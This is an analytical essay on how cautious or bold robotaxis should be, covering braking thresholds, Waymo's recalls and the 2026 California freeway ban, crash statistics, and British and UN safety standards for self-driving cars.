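Hard braking also endangers whoever is following. Suppose a robotaxi at 30 mph brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag. A driver following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the robotaxi at about 25 mph. If the robotaxi had braked at 3 m/s², the driver would have stopped with several metres to spare.

If a self-driving car brakes hard for a bag and a driver following too closely hits the car, the driver would be to blame under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). But on the counterfactual account, the needless stop harmed the driver, who would have been better off if the car had ignored the bag. A company that sets its cars to brake hard knows that many people follow at that distance.

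In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after its cars braked suddenly and two motorcycles hit them from behind, according to The Washington Times (2024). A motorcyclist has no airbag or crumple zone, so a stop that only jolts the robotaxi's passengers can badly injure the rider behind.

Waymo says its cars have had 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 48% fewer than it estimates human drivers would have had. For injury crashes of all kinds, it reports a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those it estimates for human drivers.

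Rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars have two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The cars may brake in ways that other drivers don't expect. Or they may avoid most of the crashes that a careful driver can avoid, leaving mainly those in which someone hits a car that has stopped properly at a red light. The crash totals fit both explanations, so to tell them apart, investigators would need to know which car was in front, how hard it was braking and whether it had a reason to brake.

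Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews individual crashes and partly supports each explanation. Many of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution.

### Where to set the threshold

A self-driving car's software needs a threshold for how likely a hazard must be before the car brakes hard. The threshold has to be below certainty, or the car will hit things, but high enough that the car doesn't stop for bags and shadows.

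The trade-off is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the cars in a fleet meet a million doubtful objects, of which 1,000 are real hazards. The software gives each object a score, which tends to be higher for the real ones, and brakes hard if the score is above a threshold. The scores for each kind of object form a bell curve, and the averages of the two curves are four standard deviations apart. With the threshold measured in standard deviations above the average harmless object, the results are:

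| Threshold | Needless stops | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 159 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 23 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 causes about four needless stops for each extra hazard caught. Lowering it from 3 to 2 causes about 157. The second step is worthwhile only if missing a hazard is more than 157 times as bad as a needless stop.

A self-driving car that is unsure whether something is in its path should probably brake outside a school, since failing to stop may kill a child and a needless stop at 15 mph rarely hurts anyone. On a freeway with a lorry close behind, a needless stop could itself kill someone. A single braking threshold for all roads will therefore be too high in one place or too low in another, and the car should take account of what is behind it as well as what may be in front.

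Better perception reduces missed hazards at every threshold in the table, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the two averages were five standard deviations apart, a threshold of 3 would still produce 1,350 needless stops, but the car would miss only 23 hazards instead of 159.

The car can also brake gently while it gathers more evidence. At 30 mph, waiting half a second before a hard stop adds 6.7 metres to the distance the car needs. Braking at 2 m/s² during that half-second cuts that extra distance by just over a quarter. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has lost only about 2 mph, and the driver behind has seen its brake lights.

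### When a stopped car is the hazard

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it is meant to reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. Whether stopping is safer than moving depends on where the car stops, though the name suggests that a stopped car is always safer.

A driver at 25 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 114 metres. A robotaxi stopped in a lane just beyond a bend, where drivers can see it from 60 metres away, is a nuisance on a city street but could be deadly on a freeway. Understanding AI's review included one such mistake, in which a Waymo stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

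Failing to stop can be just as dangerous. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A car can lose control in deep water. Neither "always stop" nor "keep moving on fast roads" is a safe rule, so the software has to compare the danger ahead with the danger of being hit if the car stops.

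The worst known case occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car then tried to clear the lane by pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

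Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor bump, because it gets the car out of traffic. In this case, pulling over made the woman's injuries worse. A human driver who felt that impact would surely have got out to look. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and found that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to make them more cautious about moving after a collision, which in other crashes will leave a car stopped in the road.

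Even a well-chosen stopping place can cause trouble. One night in April 2024, a Waymo heading back to its depot in San Francisco reached a closed road. Its only other way back was the freeway, which Waymo's cars then used only with a human driver on board. It pulled over out of the traffic lane in an area marked off by cones. Other cars, some driven by people, followed it into the closure, and six Waymos ended up stuck on a freeway ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo sent staff, who cleared the lanes within 30 minutes. Someone waiting in the queue said a city bus behind him couldn't take the detour.

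The company had kept its cars off freeways as a precaution, and this car had stopped as a precaution. Neither decision was foolish, but together they left the car blocking a ramp.

### When every car asks for help at once

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through thousands of dark junctions, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

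One car asking for confirmation causes little delay, but many asking at once can cause long waits. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. When 30 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. When 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour it holds 300 cars, the last of which will wait seven and a half minutes. All 300 are stopped in junctions where human drivers are already struggling.

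Human drivers also hesitate at a dark signal, but they don't all hesitate for the same reason or rely on the same 20 people. A company therefore has to judge a precaution by what happens when the whole fleet takes it at once, not by testing one car at a time. It must either hire enough staff for the worst hour or let the cars proceed slowly on their own.

### Blocked ambulances and stopped school buses

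Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco after paid rides began there. During a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes.

The harm from a two-minute delay depends on the patient. A widely used estimate in emergency medicine is that someone in cardiac arrest loses 7 to 10 percentage points of their chance of survival for every minute without defibrillation. At the official US value of $13.7 million for a life, a two-minute delay would cost that patient about $2 million to $2.7 million. The same delay costs an ordinary passenger 73 cents. Most patients in ambulances are not in cardiac arrest, but the difference in cost is so large that a car should give way even if only one ambulance in thousands is carrying a patient in cardiac arrest.

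Under rules California announced in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically order a manufacturer to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Cars already in the area must leave, Sierra Daily News reports, and the state can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't.

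This should work well for a long incident such as a fire. It will do less for a single ambulance that meets a robotaxi in a narrow street, since a company could fully obey the order and still delay the ambulance for as long as in Austin. An order to leave also doesn't help if the car has stopped because its software can't find a way out.

The other remedy is to make the cars more reluctant to block people, but this can make them drive on when they should wait. Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some Waymos stopped as they should, then drove on because their software calculated that they might be in the bus's way, according to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.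 In the first case that Waymo reported, on 22 September 2025, the car slowed to 5 mph, then passed the bus before it had pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

Waymo changed the software that November. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the change had worked, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A rule against obstruction should never have been able to override a rule that protects children crossing the road. In the last section's terms, Waymo seems to have weighed the two rules instead of ranking them.

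A car can also obstruct people when it stops to let a passenger out. Baron reports that a cyclist who was severely hurt in San Francisco claims in a lawsuit that a Waymo pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane, where a passenger opened a door into her path. If she is right, the car would have done less harm by making its passenger walk from the next corner.

### Slow trips

On an ordinary trip, nobody is hurt by arriving late, but the minutes add up. Futurism describes a comparison of 50 Waymo rides with the same trips in human-driven cars ordered by app:

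| | Waymo | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for pickup | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Average trip | 34 minutes | 15 minutes |

The Waymo trips took more than twice as long. The comparison used the times quoted at booking, so the real difference may have been larger or smaller. Including the longer wait, a Waymo passenger lost about 22 minutes per trip, which is worth about $8 at the official value of time. Waymo also charged $9.50 more before any tip.

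Careful driving can't account for most of that. A car that keeps to a 25 mph limit takes only 20% longer than one doing 30 on the same road, and both stop at the same red lights. Routes matter more. In an account published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a rider found that one trip in San Francisco took at least twice as long because the Waymo avoided freeways. Riders there and in Los Angeles complained that it took too long to cross the city before Waymo began using freeways, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A company that wants faster trips would therefore gain little by letting its cars drive more boldly on city streets.

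Delay can harm a passenger who falls ill during the trip. A taxi driver would notice, and could drive to a hospital or stop and call for help. A robotaxi continues to the address in the app. If the company's remote staff see the passenger slumped in the seat, they have to decide whether she is unconscious or asleep.

Deciding when to call an ambulance involves the same trade-off as deciding when to brake. Calling one for every sleeping passenger ties up crews that somebody else may need, but a patient may die while staff wait to be sure. Sleeping robotaxi passengers have prompted emergency calls. San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to Austin officials cited in Bloomberg's *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. The companies publish no figures on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies, so outsiders can't tell how often a call was needed. Staff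 could first speak to the passenger, flash the lights or stop the car, which would wake most sleepers and delay them by a minute or two.

### The freeway withdrawals of 2026

Twice in 2026, Waymo took its cars off all freeways because they had not been driving cautiously enough in one respect.

Waymo told NHTSA that on 11 and 19 April its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

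Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in May, said that it sped up as it reached the construction zone and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. SFist (2026) reports that a second video he posted showed a remote operator taking over the car beforehand. If so, human help was available but did not prevent the episode. Waymo said at the time that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 entries in April and May would be about one for every 47,000 times a car navigated a construction zone, but most of those zones are probably on city streets, so the freeway rate must have been higher.

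Waymo gave two causes in the recall report. Its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it was sometimes "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, some cars may have driven between the cones to avoid something else, such as merging traffic. The new software gives construction zones priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one.

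All the recalled cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but news outlets report that the public service returned in July.

Despite the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times from 1 October, according to Clubic, a French technology site. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The incident with the two police cars happened the next day on Interstate 280. The police were slowing traffic ahead of roadworks, a manoeuvre called a traffic break, and the Waymo tried to get past until an officer swerved in front of it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If it had got past, it would have driven at speed towards people who believed that no cars were coming.

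On 11 November, the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in the state. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, and that the public learned of both decisions on 17 November. Waymo may still test on freeways elsewhere with a specialist behind the wheel.

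On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers the closed lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other covers junctions where a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's signal and then something hid the officer from view, The Straits Times reports. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

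The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A ban on all freeways is a blunt measure, since most have no roadworks at any given moment, but Waymo had already tried a narrower one. On 6 November, it adjusted where its cars could drive to avoid closures, and three days later they entered closed lanes three more times, according to Clubic. CBS News reports that the DMV complained that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May.

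Waymo could not rely on remote staff to catch the errors either. If a worker takes 10 seconds to understand the scene and answer, a car at 20 mph travels 90 metres in that time, and one at 65 mph travels 290. The car can stop and wait for the answer on a city street, but on a freeway it would have to either keep driving without the answer or stop in a fast lane.

### Does the detour reduce harm?

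Suppose a passenger who would have taken the freeway now travels 12 miles by city streets. The freeway route would take about 17 minutes, with 10 miles at 60 mph and 2 miles on streets at an average of 18 mph, including stops. Using only streets, at the same average speed, the trip takes 40 minutes.

The detour also changes her risk. Freeways have no junctions or oncoming traffic and hardly any pedestrians, so they usually have fewer deaths per mile than city streets. But crashes there are more severe when they do happen, as a Waymo engineer told Baron. For the streets, take the 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres assumed for the best-speed formula, which is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, and suppose that the freeway has half that:

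| Deaths per 100 million trips | By freeway | By city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Average human driver | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| Robotaxi 80% safer on all roads | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Robotaxi 80% safer on streets, no safer on freeways | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The detour makes the trip more dangerous as well as longer if the robotaxi's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as on streets, but it more than halves the risk if the robotaxi is no safer than a human on freeways. The two routes are equally safe if the robotaxi has 60% fewer deaths per freeway mile than a human driver. Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's reduction is larger or smaller than that, because its published comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, as Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission.

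Some passengers will not accept a 40-minute trip and will order a car with a human driver instead. Koopman expects losing freeways to hurt Waymo most on airport trips. Cars can still reach San Francisco's airport without using a freeway, but he called that "not a lot of fun", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). By the figures above, a passenger who switches to a human driver on the freeway faces a higher risk than in the robotaxi on either route.

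The 23 extra minutes are worth about $8.50 at the official value of time. Under the usual method, saving that much would justify 62 more deaths per 100 million trips, which would favour the freeway even if robotaxis there were ten times as deadly per mile as human drivers. No regulator should accept that, both because the number of deaths is so high and because the people working in the closed lane gain nothing from the passenger's quicker trip.

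Counting only the workers gives a fairer test of the ban. Suppose that a tenth of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would have used a freeway, and that the ban adds 23 minutes to each of those rides, with one passenger in each. The lost time is worth about $424,000 a week, which adds up to the value of one statistical life every 32 weeks. In October and early November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes about twice a week. At that rate, they would do so about 62 times in 32 weeks. If more than one in 62 of those entries would kill a worker, the ban is worth its cost even without giving the workers' lives extra weight.

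Waymo says that nobody was hurt when its cars entered closed lanes, but 11 entries without injury are statistically consistent with a risk of death as high as one in four per entry. A person hit at more than 50 mph has a more than 80% chance of dying. With so little evidence, the DMV was right to make Waymo prove that its cars can recognise closed lanes before they encounter more workers there.

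## Judging whether a car is too cautious or too bold

California's DMV will let Waymo back on the state's freeways once the company shows that its cars no longer enter closed lanes. That condition covers one fault. To judge a car's driving as a whole, a regulator needs a standard to compare it with, and the usual standards can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose average human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and careful drivers have 50. A robotaxi fleet with 60 over the same distance is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. A fleet with 20 is safer than both. But if one of those 20 crashes happened because a car ran a red light it had detected, the person it hit can still argue that the company did not take reasonable care.

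A positive risk balance requires self-driving cars to cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace, and the usual test is to compare a fleet with average drivers. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* accepts this requirement as a minimum but warns that a fair comparison is hard to make. The human figures include drunk drivers, teenagers, bad weather and cars more than 20 years old, while a robotaxi is new and often drives on good roads at low speeds.

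The careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver because it leaves out drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In Britain, people already commit an offence if their driving falls below it. It also sets some limit on caution, since British driving examiners can fail a learner for undue hesitation. A requirement to have fewer crashes than average drivers sets no such limit, because a fleet that never left the depot would meet it.

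US safety recalls and engineering standards use another test, the absence of unreasonable risk. In practice, Koopman writes, this means the car has no specific fault that someone can identify and fix. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous, yet there might be no defect to justify a recall.

### The negligence formula

Courts decide whether someone took reasonable care after a person has been hurt. Some American courts use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. The law requires a precaution if

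$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Passing 100 metres of stopped vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 mph delays a single passenger by an amount of time worth less than 6 cents. With a death valued at $13.7 million, the car should take the slower speed under the formula if doing so would prevent more than one death in about 250 million such passes. The formula for the best speed makes the same trade-off. A car already at its best speed does not need to slow down further, because the extra delay would cost more than the harm it prevented.

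*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software should do this calculation for autonomous systems. Manufacturers now tend to run simulations and define what is foreseeable as the range of speeds, positions and other values that occur in them. Kraus and colleagues object that the simulations may never include a child running after a ball, which any driver would expect.

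They would replace those ranges with a library of scenarios. One expert builds each scenario, and another checks that the behaviour it requires is reasonable for a self-driving car. They avoid using a human as the model because a car may predict movements better than a person at high speed, but be worse at understanding a cyclist who is trying to make eye contact. The software then calculates three quantities:

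- The burden is the difference between the cost the real car expected and the cost of acting as a reasonable car would have.
- The probability is the chance that the reasonable car would still end up in a crash, starting from a chosen moment beforehand.
- The loss comes from a table of average costs, based on insurance or court data.

If the burden is less than probability times loss, they call the harm reasonably foreseeable, and the company could be liable. They illustrate this with a child who follows a ball into the road, first on a quiet street and then on a busy highway:

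| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the real car expected | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of stopping abruptly | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Probability × loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Reasonably foreseeable? | Yes | No |

The street example uses a 60% chance of death, a 25% chance of serious injury and a 15% chance of no accident, with losses of $1,869,000, $162,000 and $7,100 respectively. These numbers are only illustrative, but the method's verdict depends heavily on its inputs. In the highway example, the cost of stopping is higher than the loss from a death, which in effect assumes that a driver behind will kill the passenger. If that happened only one time in ten, the cost of stopping would fall to about $196,000 and the verdict would reverse.

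The burden also depends partly on the real car's own cost estimate. If the car underestimates the danger of driving on, its estimate will be too low and stopping will look more burdensome, which could help its manufacturer in court. Whoever runs the calculation also has to choose when it starts. Kraus and colleagues start it three seconds before the crash on the street and two on the highway, which is possible only because they know when the crash happened.

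Lawyers also usually treat whether a harm was foreseeable and whether a precaution was worth taking as separate questions. A driver can foresee that a child might run onto a highway and still be right not to brake hard in front of a lorry. The proposal is more useful for making a company disclose the values it assigns to burden, probability and loss than for deciding a case.

### Britain's draft principles

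The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish a statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must consider this statement when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and when reporting each year on how such vehicles perform. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

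The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), appeared in June. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and temporary restrictions such as roadworks.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
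6. Improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for.
10. Take account of the territory they drive in. Any human drivers used for comparison should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

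The first principle rules out speeding to match the traffic, and the third and fourth can require a speed well below the limit. None of the ten principles mentions delay or obstruction, though the first covers obstruction indirectly because the Highway Code tells drivers not to hold up a long queue. Someone could still argue that a car that stopped whenever it was unsure satisfied most of the list. A short, explicit rule against needless obstruction would prevent that argument.

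The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, that a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and that collision figures arrive too late for a decision on approval, so it chose to describe behaviour that an examiner can test. It expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but will need checking, because software can drive well in a test and still fail in a situation the examiner didn't think of.

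The draft leaves cyber security, the ability to explain decisions, software updates, seatbelts and passengers' wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system. It also rejects a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody has defined one and partly because the department expects it to delay the safety benefits.

The department had asked for evidence before writing the draft. Its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 replies, including 11 from safety and road user groups, 9 from insurers and 7 from developers or manufacturers. None came from a disability group, although disabled people may lose the most if a cautious car refuses trips. One respondent warned that overly cautious cars could provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

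The consultation on the draft standard closed on 9 September. Industry bodies mostly liked the draft. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) calls it a sensible foundation, and the technology trade association techUK supports it but wants more guidance on applying it. The law firm Stewarts wanted stronger wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently.

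In October, the department still had to analyse the responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Parliament must also approve the final text. Local authorities may pay more attention to obstruction. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists traffic and congestion, accessibility and emergency services alongside road danger among its criteria for consenting to robotaxi services.

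### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for identical rules on automated driving under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote and approved the rules unanimously, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each must write the rules into its own law before they become binding there.

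Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July. The regulation will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than a fifth) object.

Like the British draft, the regulation requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. It covers the manufacturer's practices in more detail. The company must have an audited safety management system, keep monitoring its vehicles and present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). The company may not rely on software that modifies itself while driving, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

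The weak point is that manufacturers can define the careful driver themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they have applied the idea. They may compare the car with a model of a driver, check its behaviour against a list, or do both, and the guidance does not presume that either method is better. Two companies could therefore choose careful drivers who pass the same school at different speeds, such as 17 mph and 10 mph, and each could show that its car is as safe as the driver it chose.

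An authority can prevent this by choosing the driver itself instead of leaving the choice to the manufacturer. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition for automated lane keeping in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That definition still leaves room for argument.

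### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The British consultation relies on older ones, from peer-reviewed research by Waymo that ends in January 2025, and on a study of insurance claims that used Waymo's data:

| Measure | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
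|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 271.3 million | 82% |
| Front-to-rear crashes with an injury | 271.3 million | 48% |
| Intersection crashes with an injury | 271.3 million | 96% |
| Crashes with a serious injury | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Pedestrian crashes with an injury | 56.7 million | 92% |
| Cyclist crashes with an injury | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Motorcycle crashes with an injury | 56.7 million | 82% |
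| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |

Chance alone can't explain the overall reduction. Waymo's cars had about 185 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 1,026 estimated for human drivers. If crashes happen at random and the human estimate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 79% to 84%. The interval for front-to-rear crashes is wider, from 36% to 58%, because Waymo's cars had only 88 of them.

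Serious injuries are rarer, so their figure is less certain. An 85% reduction could mean 2 crashes where 13 were expected. The interval would then run from 44% to 98%, or from a moderate improvement to the elimination of almost all such crashes.

Errors in the estimate for human drivers could matter more than chance. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to adjust it upwards, and the size of the reduction depends partly on that adjustment. Waymo also has an interest in the result. Peer review checks its methods, but outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis without the company's data. The figures combine years of driving by different versions of the software, so they may not describe the version on the road today.

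Waymo's crash reductions are measured against the human drivers on the road, while British and UN rules use careful drivers as the standard. Suppose careful drivers have half as many crashes of every type as the average driver. Compared with them, Waymo's 82% reduction shrinks to 64%, and its 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes disappears. The front-to-rear result may not reflect badly on the cars, since other drivers cause many of those crashes by running into them. But a large reduction against the average does not prove that a car drives carefully in every respect.

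### How many miles a death rate needs

The table has no row for deaths. No company has driven enough to support a statistically credible claim about them, according to Koopman.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate of 30 billion test miles shows the difficulty. They take the human rate as one death per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to do a thousand times better, so the target is one per billion hours, or one per 30 billion miles at 30 mph. If a car causes deaths at an average rate of $p$ per hour, the probability that it causes none in $n$ hours is about

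$$e^{-pn}$$

Thirty billion miles is about 110 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven. Even over that distance, a car that only just met the target would have a 37% chance of causing no deaths, so causing none would be weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about 90 billion miles without causing a death.

Showing that a car is merely no deadlier than human drivers takes much less. With the human rate at 7.5 deaths per billion kilometres, or about 1.2 per 100 million miles, the distance needed for 95% confidence depends on how many deaths occur along the way:

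| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 390 million |
| 2 | 520 million |

Waymo has passed the first of these distances, but the calculation assumes that the cars and roads stayed the same. A major software update or a move onto freeways weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

Delay is far easier to measure than the risk of death because every trip provides evidence. If the difference between a robotaxi's journey time and a careful driver's has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, about 1,500 trips are enough to measure the average difference to within half a minute. A company can learn that its cars are too slow in a day, but it may take years to discover that they kill too many people. This steadily tempts engineers to make the cars bolder.

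Regulators can partly correct for this by counting events that happen more often than deaths. Some respondents to the British call for evidence wanted companies to report all near misses, since these can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Others sensibly wanted the government to define a near miss first, because otherwise the company with the broadest definition will look the most dangerous.

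### When the total hides who is hurt

Koopman's main objection to a positive risk balance would apply even if the figures were perfect. He asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States became self-driving overnight and that annual road deaths fell from about 40,000 to 10,000. In his example, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Hardly anyone would find that result acceptable, despite the fall in total deaths.

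He stresses that he does not expect this to happen. The example shows, as intended, that safety involves more than a lower total. But it combines two objections, that the deaths all fall on one group and that they all result from reckless driving the company could easily prevent. Most people would condemn a company that let its cars keep running red lights, whoever the victims were.

Another of his examples shows how the two can differ. Robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths in the United States would rise from about 7,500 a year to about 22,500. Total deaths would still fall by nearly half, but many of the additional pedestrians killed would be people who can't afford the rides that made everyone else safer. A regulator should reject this even if no single fault explains the extra pedestrian deaths, because pedestrians would be put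 at greater risk to make other people safer.

Koopman therefore wants companies to meet several minimum requirements. They include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and an ability to avoid crashes comparable to that of a competent professional driver. A company could not make up for failing one requirement by doing better on another. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. In the terms used for driving policies, he treats the requirements as constraints rather than combining them into a single objective.

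Britain's sixth principle has a similar purpose, but "disproportionate" is vague and there will be little evidence. Pedestrians make up just under a fifth of US road deaths. A fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier to them than human drivers are. The distance would be far greater for children on school crossings. Regulators can learn less from deaths as the group becomes more specific, so they have to look at injuries and at behaviour such as speeding past schools.

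Most of Koopman's requirements concern safety, and he counts blocking emergency vehicles as a safety problem. He also worries that cheap robotaxis will increase total driving and draw people away from public transport, which is safer per passenger-mile. One reader replied that people could not otherwise have made some of the extra trips, and that the value of those trips should be weighed against the added risk. The reader is right, particularly about passengers who can't drive. Koopman's measure, deaths per head of population, leaves out the value of trips, so a robotaxi service would score best on it if nobody used the service.

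### The cost of waiting

The main argument against demanding too much safety from self-driving cars before allowing them is that people keep dying in human-driven cars while regulators wait. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing self-driving cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the scenarios they simulated, the earlier introduction saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

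The model's dates for widespread deployment were too early, but the British government uses the same reasoning to argue against a safety standard higher than that of a careful and competent human driver. The result depends on the assumptions that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, and that the public continues to accept them after they kill people.

A simple calculation shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose cars that are 10% safer than human drivers cover a tenth of US driving for ten years. With 40,000 road deaths a year, that saves 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over the decade. Later cars, 80% safer than human drivers, then cover half of all driving and save 16,000 lives a year. If a scandal in the early years delays the later cars by more than three months, the early start leads to more deaths than it prevents. If early experience instead brings them forward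 by three months, the number of lives saved by starting early doubles to 8,000.

Nobody can predict the delay that precisely, and the example could support either side equally well. But it shows why concentrated harm matters even to someone who cares only about total harm, since a pattern of schoolchildren's deaths would surely delay adoption by more than three months.

A regulator can also allow the driving that has gone well and forbid the part that hasn't, as California has done with freeways, so the choice is rarely between releasing a car everywhere and keeping it off the road. In Koopman's school example, a regulator could make the company fix the cars' response to red lights, and nobody would have to choose between 40,000 deaths and 10,000. The case against waiting is strongest when the remaining danger is spread thinly and nobody knows how to remove it. Waiting for a repair does little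 harm when the fault is known and a restriction would contain it.
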